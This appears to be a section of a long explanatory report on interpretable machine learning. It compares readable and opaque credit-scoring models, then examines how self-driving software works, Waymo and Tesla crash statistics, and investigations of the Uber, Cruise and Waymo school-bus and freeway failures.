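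Readable models performed about as well as less readable ones in the first two studies and worse in the other two. The most obvious difference is that the first two studies used additive models flexible enough to fit curves, while the other two used logistic regression. Baesens and colleagues did not test an explainable boosting machine. They also did not divide numerical features into bands, which had improved logistic regression by 0.03 on the FICO data, almost as much as the gap they found. But bands are not always enough, because the logistic regression on the Taiwanese data used them and still trailed by 0.056.

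The Lending Club result suggests that a lender should try an explainable boosting machine before concluding that it needs a black box. It is not good evidence that readable models are better, because Schwartz and colleagues did not tune XGBoost extensively. Using 10 features gave almost the same performance as using the full set, and adding nine pairs of features improved another accuracy measure by at most 0.4%.

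Black boxes are also improving. The best method that Baesens and colleagues tested was TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained on many other tables of data. It takes a lender's past cases as input and makes predictions without further training. Its average AUC was 0.764, and it beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets. But it underestimated the default rate on every dataset, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while logistic regression was almost exactly right overall. A lender would have to correct this before using the probabilities to set interest rates.

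Lenders could also use a hybrid of a readable model and an opaque one. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* adds a boosted-tree correction to a logistic regression, and this matched XGBoost on the Taiwanese data. However, by the study's measure, the logistic regression supplied at least 90% of the prediction for only 6.3% of borrowers. The researchers also used the method to predict who had a bank account in East African data. People with no more than a primary education were 32 percentage points more likely than better-educated people to be in the group whose predictions depended most on the opaque correction.

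### What a small gain is worth

Zhao and Cochran's simulation roughly estimates what XGBoost's 0.018 gain in AUC is worth to a lender. Suppose a lender has a million applicants a year, 2.3% of whom would default, and refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 5%.

| | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 749,000 | 760,000 |
| Defaulters approved | 5,060 | 4,347 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 743,940 | 755,653 |

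If each default costs $5,000 and each borrower who repays brings in $150, XGBoost saves about $3.6 million on defaults and earns about $1.8 million from extra customers. That $5.3 million a year would easily pay for a team to check and explain the model. A lender with 10,000 applicants would gain about $53,000, which might not cover one employee's salary.

The dollar amounts are invented, but the calculation shows why a large bank might care about a difference that looks trivial in a research paper. The difference matters to applicants too, since nearly 12,000 more people who would repay get credit. Testing Rudin's argument, though, requires comparing XGBoost with the best readable model, and the gain would be smaller if an explainable boosting machine closed part of the gap.

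### Objections to readable models

Simple models may be less accurate on lenders' private data, which could contain more interactions than public datasets do. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when complex interactions dominate. TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on both of the proprietary datasets that Baesens and colleagues used, but the comparison didn't include an explainable boosting machine, so it doesn't show that those lenders needed a black box.

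A lender could settle the question for its own data by testing both kinds of model. Rudin suggests requiring organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A stricter proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The reporting rule seems easier to justify on current evidence, because it would produce the missing comparisons without assuming their results.

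The evidence is stronger for a second objection, that simple models can discriminate through proxies. A model could penalize graduates of historically Black colleges through one readable line that deducts points for a college's high default rate, the feature at issue in the Earnest settlement. Readability makes the feature easier to find and question, but an examiner still has to compare outcomes across groups to measure the harm.

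A readable formula may also mean little to an applicant. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that equally accurate additive models can have very different curves, so some will be easier to follow than others. Even specialists can misread these models. Schwartz and colleagues thought one of their grids made no financial sense because it seemed to show that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default. But a grid in an explainable boosting machine only adjusts the total from the separate curves for the two features. Those curves showed risk falling with income and rising with loan size, so these borrowers could still have had a low overall risk.

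This objection is strongest when a lender plans to give applicants the formula itself. It does not count against using readable models to help developers and examiners find faults, or to calculate the reasons for a letter, though someone still has to turn the calculation into useful reasons. When Chen and colleagues listed the four most important factors for one high-risk borrower, two were "AverageMInFile is 48 or less" and "AverageMInFile is 69 or less". Both mean the borrower has a short credit history, so a lender would need to combine them and put them into plain English.

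## How does machine learning drive a car, and how safe is it?

Models simple enough for a person to read suit lending better than driving. A self-driving car has to turn camera images, and often laser measurements, into steering and braking, and nobody has found a short formula for that. Engineers therefore rely on large neural networks and have to decide where in the system to produce intermediate results that a person can check.

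### Driver assistance and self-driving

The engineering body SAE International sorts vehicle automation into numbered levels. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, explains the two most relevant here. A Level 2 system helps with the driving, but a person has to stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. Carmakers sell these systems to the public, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is one of them despite its name. A Level 4 system does all the driving without supervision under certain conditions, such as within part of a city. Waymo's taxis use a Level 4 system.

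A Level 2 crash rate measures the software and the driver together, so it can't show how often the software would crash without a supervising driver. Supervision also has its own risks. IIHS notes that it is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 25 mph, or about 11 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead. A modular system deals with this in four steps:

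- **Perception** turns the sensor data into a list of objects. One entry might be a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the right of the car's path, walking left at 1.4 metres per second.
- **Prediction** estimates where each object will go. It puts the pedestrian in the car's path in about one second.
- **Planning** compares possible paths and picks one, in this case braking hard without leaving the lane.
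- **Control** converts that path into brake pressure and steering.

With firm braking, the car needs about 9 metres to stop, plus the 2 metres it travels during the four steps if they take 0.2 seconds. It stops about 9 metres short of the pedestrian. Another 0.8 seconds of delay would use up that margin.

If the car brakes late, an engineer can read the record of each step to look for the cause. The pedestrian may have been missing from the list, or the list may have been right but the prediction step wrongly forecast that the pedestrian would wait beside the van. Engineers can also test perception separately by running it on scenes whose contents they already know.

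The drawback is that planning receives only the information the list has an entry for. If there is no entry for where a pedestrian is looking, planning can't use that information, even though the camera recorded it. Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, argues in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

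An end-to-end driving model replaces the four steps with a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path. Training adjusts the whole network to improve the path, so the network can learn to use a pedestrian's gaze without anyone defining it. If the car stops late, the engineer has the images, the path and every number the network computed in between, but none of those numbers is labelled "pedestrian". The engineer can rerun the scene with the pedestrian removed or a step further out, and see whether the path changes. It is much harder to find out whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or wrongly predicted where they were going, because it may not do those two things separately.

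A vision-language-action driving model takes in images, can write out its reasoning in words, and outputs a path. The model in *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) receives camera images, an instruction such as "turn left", and the car's speed and recent actions. It learns to write down the critical objects, an explanation and the intended manoeuvre before it produces the path. Near the van, it might write that a pedestrian is emerging and the car should brake.

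The engineer again has something to read, but the car's path may not depend on this text as it does on the object list. In a modular system, the planner learns about the pedestrian only from that list. Here the network can also compute the path directly from the images, so the text could be right while the path is wrong. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested 13 models and found that language and action were statistically uncorrelated across them.

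### Learning by copying and by practice

Developers usually begin with imitation learning, which trains a network to reproduce what a human driver did. They treat the human's path as a series of steps y*₁, y*₂ and so on, and minimize

loss = −average of log π(y*ₜ | earlier steps, X)

where X is the information available to the model and π is the probability the model gives to the human's next step. The loss is low when the model considers the human's choices likely.

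This formula doesn't measure whether a path is safe. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that if the correct value is 31.5, the loss isn't designed to penalise 21.4 more than 31.4. Training by imitation also narrows the range of paths a model produces. When the researchers sampled eight four-second paths per scene from one such model, the paths ended an average of only 20 centimetres apart.

Reinforcement learning, the usual second stage, has the model propose paths and rewards the better ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues start from a standard driving score:

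score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

A path that hits the pedestrian scores zero, however smooth it is. A path that brakes hard might get 0.5 for progress, 1 for time to collision and 0 for comfort, giving an overall score of 0.625. A common method then compares each path's score with the group's average. If imitation has led the model to propose eight nearly identical paths, they all score about the same, and the model learns almost nothing from comparing them.

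A reward also has the incompleteness problem that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe. The formula above has no term for passing a stopped school bus, so training on it alone would not penalize a model for passing one.

### When more information makes a worse driver

A network trained by imitation can also predict the human driver's actions correctly for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard hidden. Both closely match the driver's recorded actions, but only the second drives well.

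The first network has learned to brake when the light is on. This works on the recordings, where the light is on whenever the car is braking. On the road, the light comes on only after the car has started to brake, so the network doesn't brake when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

The dashboard case is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in experiments. They modified several Atari games so that a small number on the screen showed the player's previous move. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's moves better in recordings it had not trained on, but played the game worse.

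They also reanalyzed results from Wang and colleagues, who had trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only some of the networks received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen human driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

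The networks with more information predicted human driving better but drove much worse. The collision figures had wide margins (±5.72 and ±2.55), so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single row. The networks probably drove worse because past positions show what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing. A network that learns to do the same will be right nearly all the time, but not when a pedestrian appears.

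Imitation learns p(A | X), the chance of each action A given the inputs X, but a dependable driver needs p(A | do(X)), the chance of each action if someone had set those inputs by hand. For example, switching on the brake light by hand would not make a human driver brake.

Recordings alone generally can't separate the two, so de Haan and colleagues gathered more evidence. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs hidden, then looked for which inputs to hide to get the best behaviour. They either asked an expert what to do in situations where hiding different inputs led to different actions, or let the network act with different inputs hidden and scored the results.

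*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a well-known failure of imitation learning, in which a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. It calls this family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem", and notes that no fix for one form has been shown to work for another. Some researchers instead blame the network's small errors in copying a human driver, which they think take the car into situations the human never recorded.

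Accuracy on recorded drives is a poor test of a driving model. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites findings that models can score competitively using only the car's own motion and route, with no view of the road. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that end-to-end models often do well on recordings but much worse in closed-loop tests, where the model's actions affect what happens next. Its own improved model had a success rate of only 48.64% on one demanding closed-loop benchmark.

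Lenders usually judge a model by its accuracy on records it has not seen. In the Grand Theft Auto results, choosing a model by that test would have meant choosing the one that drove worse. If an explanation showed that a network relied on the brake light, developers could find the fault before the car moved. A simulated drive would also show that the car drives badly, but not why.

### The cars on the road in late 2026

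Waymo is the largest driverless operator in the United States. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Its service had reached 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day. Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive there.

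Waymo's system combines the designs described above. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes three connected networks. A fast one combines camera, laser and radar data and identifies objects. A slower one, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A third uses their outputs to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path. The design is end-to-end in the sense that Waymo trains the networks together, but they also output objects and road layouts that engineers can check.

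In the case of the pedestrian behind the van, an engineer could therefore see whether the fast network had detected a person. That wouldn't fully explain a late stop, because the networks also pass each other learned numbers that nobody can interpret, and the car's path may depend on those.

A separate system checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer "non-negotiable" and warns that pure end-to-end models risk "black box failures". The layer uses AI too, so Waymo also has to validate it. The layer also depends on accurate information about the scene. In the January 2026 school-bus case in Austin, a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer.

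Tesla used to have a modular system. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the modular system was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult", so Tesla replaced it with an end-to-end model, which uses a single network for the whole task. The British company Wayve also uses an end-to-end model and says this makes it easier to adapt to new cities.

Waymo has a commercial reason to emphasize the risks of its rivals' approach. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car can't refresh and try again. Understanding AI argues that both sides exaggerate their differences. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and without its fast network, Waymo's system would be much like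 what Tesla and Wayve describe.

Tesla's driverless service is newer and much smaller than Waymo's. On September 3, Tesla announced that its cars had driven a million miles without an onboard safety monitor (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On December 2, it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but it was unclear whether that total included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Baidu's Apollo Go operates mainly in China, outside the US crash-reporting system that most published safety comparisons use.

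### How often Waymo's cars crash

The largest comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo itself. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts every qualifying crash, whoever was at fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
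|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals on graphs without listing the numbers, so the intervals in the last column are estimates based on the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply. They assume the human benchmark is exact and account only for chance, not for mistakes in how the comparison was set up.

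The top row is the most striking and is based on the fewest events. Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes, where average human drivers would have had 58. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would double the rate, though the reduction would still be about 90%. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable one.

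The human benchmark comes from police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also assumes that 32% are never reported to the police, which raises the human rate by about 47%. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

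The average human driver is a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Comparing Waymo with that average is the right way to estimate how many crashes it prevents by replacing typical driving, but it doesn't show whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says the mileage data for that second comparison do not exist. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, and these cities get little snow. Analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

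The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features, so newer cars do not explain the gap.

In the main independent study, IIHS took crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and cases that weren't real crashes, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places. With so few crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

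Results varied a lot between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though on a small sample. For injury crashes across all four cities, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, so Waymo's method is unlikely to have produced the result. The underlying data could still contain errors, because IIHS also relied on Waymo's mileage and on companies' reports of their own crashes.

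*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with those reports. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the companies' written accounts. In 26 cases where the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, the model reached the same conclusion from the text only 7 times. The accounts also often left out facts recorded elsewhere on the form, such as police involvement or an airbag deployment. Anyone who judges severity mainly from the written accounts could therefore miss some of the more serious crashes.

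Jang also examined whether driverless crashes injure fewer people because the cars are often empty. About 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Someone was injured in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. Counting only occupied self-driving cars raises the 28% to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap. Empty cars affect how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell about as much as injury crashes. This answers the objection well for the comparison as a whole, but empty cars probably still account for some of the fall in injuries.

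The improvement also depends on the type of crash. By Waymo's count, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where average human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end injury crashes, Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang studied, the self-driving car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind (95% interval 5 to 23). Good software can stop a car from hitting the one ahead but has less control over the driver behind. Self-driving cars may also contribute to some of these crashes if they brake abruptly.

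### Tesla and the other companies

Nobody can calculate a similar rate for most other driverless fleets. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not how far their cars have driven, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. Jang avoided the problem by comparing types of crash instead of rates, but at least 79% of the driverless crashes in that comparison involved Waymo cars.

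In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). This is weak evidence of safety, because a fleet that had injury crashes as often as human drivers do in Waymo's cities would have about a one in four chance of covering that distance without one.

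Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals in its taxi version, was in eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports, however, that four of these happened during driverless taxi service, at about 8 km/h or less, and that both crashes with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver aboard. We can't calculate a crash rate from either count without knowing how far the cars drove over the same period.

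Far more people use Tesla's supervised system. Tesla says it has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) disputes this, arguing that crashes have risen faster than miles driven. Airbag crashes away from highways rose 186% in a year, to 414 between January and September. City driving also made up a growing share of the miles, which would raise the crash rate even if the software had not changed. The figures are a reason to doubt Tesla's claim, but they don't establish that its system has become less safe than human drivers. Outsiders will find it hard to settle the matter because NHTSA's public records are redacted, including those on three more fatal crashes that Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

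Waymo's record is a poor guide to how well other self-driving software drives. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate.

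## What must be explained after a self-driving car fails?

Crash rates can show that a fleet of self-driving cars hits people less often than human drivers do, but not why a particular car failed or whether it will fail the same way again. To find that out, investigators have to explain what the software did. They also have to explain what the company did, because its staff set the software's limits, ran the tests and decided what to tell regulators.

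### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the system's logs.

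| Seconds before impact | What the system labelled Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
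| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the system failed to predict where she was going. It made predictions by combining an object's past positions with a typical goal for that kind of object. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. Whenever the system changed an object's label, it discarded the object's past positions. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but each change of label erased the evidence that she was moving. The system never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

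A rough calculation from the logged speeds shows how much the lost history mattered. When the system first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. Uber had limited how hard the system could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so a correct prediction then would have let it stop just in time. When the system did predict a collision, the car was about 22 metres from her.

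The system then waited a second before responding. Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator that the delay had begun. After that second, the braking Uber permitted could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. At 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

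The NTSB could identify these faults because Uber's system was modular and logged its labels, predicted paths and braking plans separately. An end-to-end model might have had no labels to log. The logs show that the system misclassified Herzberg as a vehicle, but not why. Because the logs came from Uber, investigators checked the car's recorded movements against data from Volvo's control modules, but those modules did not record how Uber's software had labelled her.

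Other evidence showed why supervision failed. A cabin camera showed that the operator was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about a second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when they watch an automated system.

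Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the companies thought the two would interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated its braking system with 20 variations of her movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to brake hard even when it couldn't avoid a crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. That is good evidence that Uber had fixed the fault in this scene, but little evidence of how the software would perform in scenes that nobody had yet recorded.

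Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked but ran over her, then stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

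Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the car's data. Their report, published in January 2024, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car responded by pulling out of traffic, which is often sensible after a minor side impact. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software didn't keep track of them. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed how they responded after a collision.

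This explains the software's mistake, but Cruise lost its permits over a mistake its staff made in reporting the crash. They knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting officials, but they played the video, or tried to, without mentioning the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that they had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, and that a bad internet connection had probably stopped some officials from seeing all of it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, said it learned of the pullover from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24.

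Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty. It later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise was paying to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Findings this damaging to the client are easier to believe than an exoneration would have been.

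A more interpretable model would not have prevented any of this. Cruise's engineers could find out what the car had done, but officials who didn't know it had moved a second time had no reason to ask why.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo disclosed a cause for its school-bus failures fairly quickly, but that cause may not explain all of them. The software release at fault reached most of its cars in mid-September 2025. According to Waymo's later recall report to NHTSA, its engineers noticed in October that cars were passing stopped buses more often, and worked out why. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after seeing a media report of the Atlanta incident.

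Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but that feature could override the need to stay stopped while a school bus had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17. A week later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented and asked whether Waymo had a fix and planned a recall. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars on December 10.

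According to Education Week (2026), the Austin district had documented 23 incidents by January 23, 2026, when the NTSB opened an investigation, and some of them happened after the recall. In the January 12 incident, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, but it passed the bus after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. The NTSB reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Their drivers' behaviour doesn't excuse Waymo's, but it makes the comparison with human driving less one-sided than the number of violations suggests.

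Because most of the known incidents came after the fix, NHTSA opened a recall query on November 6, 2026, to investigate whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal reports that the query covers 2,895 cars and that NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

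### Waymo on closed freeways

A similar sequence occurred on freeways in 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo's cars drove into construction zones around Phoenix six times in April, and that on May 18 seven of its cars drove between the cones closing a lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June. It began installing a fix on June 16 and returned to freeways on June 25, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, a copy of NHTSA's recall entry.

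On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from California freeways starting November 11. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt on Route 101, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

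Waymo announced two more recalls on November 20, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo's filing on the closed lanes described 11 incidents and did not include a final fix (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

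### How can a regulator tell whether a fix worked?

NHTSA's finding that most school-bus incidents came after the fix doesn't show that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it, and nearly a year then passed before NHTSA opened its query. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly number fell from 10 to 3. If Waymo also had more cars on the road after the fix, the number of incidents per bus encountered would have fallen even further.

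A regulator needs to know how often self-driving cars encountered a stopped school bus, as well as how often they passed one. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* required Waymo to state how many times each of its cars had encountered one.

A lower rate still wouldn't show that the fix was responsible. Waymo's November 2025 release also contained other improvements to how its cars behave around school buses, and one of those could have helped instead. To test the fix alone, engineers could replay the recorded incidents in simulation with the old software, check that the car moves off, and then change only the part that Waymo blamed. If the car now stays put, even when they vary the street, the angle of the bus and the traffic behind it, Waymo has good evidence that it found a cause.

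The way the car ranks priorities might not be the only cause. In January, a remote worker gave the wrong answer when a car requested help, and changing how the car ranks priorities would not fix that. NHTSA needs to know the cause of each later incident because the remedy depends on it. If the logs show that a car moved off to avoid blocking the bus, the original fix failed. If the car didn't recognise the flashing lights, Waymo has a separate problem with perception. If a remote worker made the mistake, Waymo may need to change what it shows workers, or stop allowing a car to pass a bus on the basis of a single answer.

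The official explanation for the June freeway recall is vague. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars could enter construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" didn't recognise the zone. A car that detects the cones but drives past them to avoid something else needs a different repair from one that doesn't recognise what they mark. The "and/or" makes it unclear how many incidents had each cause. When cars entered another closure in November, nobody outside Waymo could tell from this explanation whether the cause was an old fault or a new one.

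NHTSA's school-bus request was much more demanding. For every incident, the agency asked for video alongside the car's planned path and its predicted paths for other road users. It also asked for "a brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to a collision or possible traffic violation. If the video did not make the behaviour "fully interpretable", Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision. Refusing could cost the company up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

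The regulator also needs to know what new problems the fix might cause. Waymo's cars moved off partly because they were designed not to obstruct priority vehicles. A car that never moves near a bus could block an ambulance, so tests of the fix should include cases where the car should move.

### What companies must report and record

No US federal agency approves driving software before a company puts it on the road. NHTSA relies on recalls, investigations and a standing order, first issued in 2021, that requires companies to report crashes. When a Waymo car struck the child in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, Waymo told the agency that day and filed its required report five days later, according to NHTSA. Companies reported 927 crashes in one recent 12-month period, according to a California State Assembly paper.

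The order covers crashes, so it doesn't require a report when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. That helps explain why NHTSA first heard about the Atlanta incident from the media. Recall reports must describe the defect and the remedy, but companies can file them before they have a remedy. After Waymo recalled cars that could drive into floodwater, NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing the remedy.

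California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a data recorder that stores information about the driving system's sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. That would have covered all of Uber's failure to recognise Herzberg, but not Cruise's pullover, which came after the collision, or the school-bus incidents, which involved no collision. The state updated its regulations in April 2026, as announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies now have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe. Police can also cite the company when its car breaks a traffic law, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

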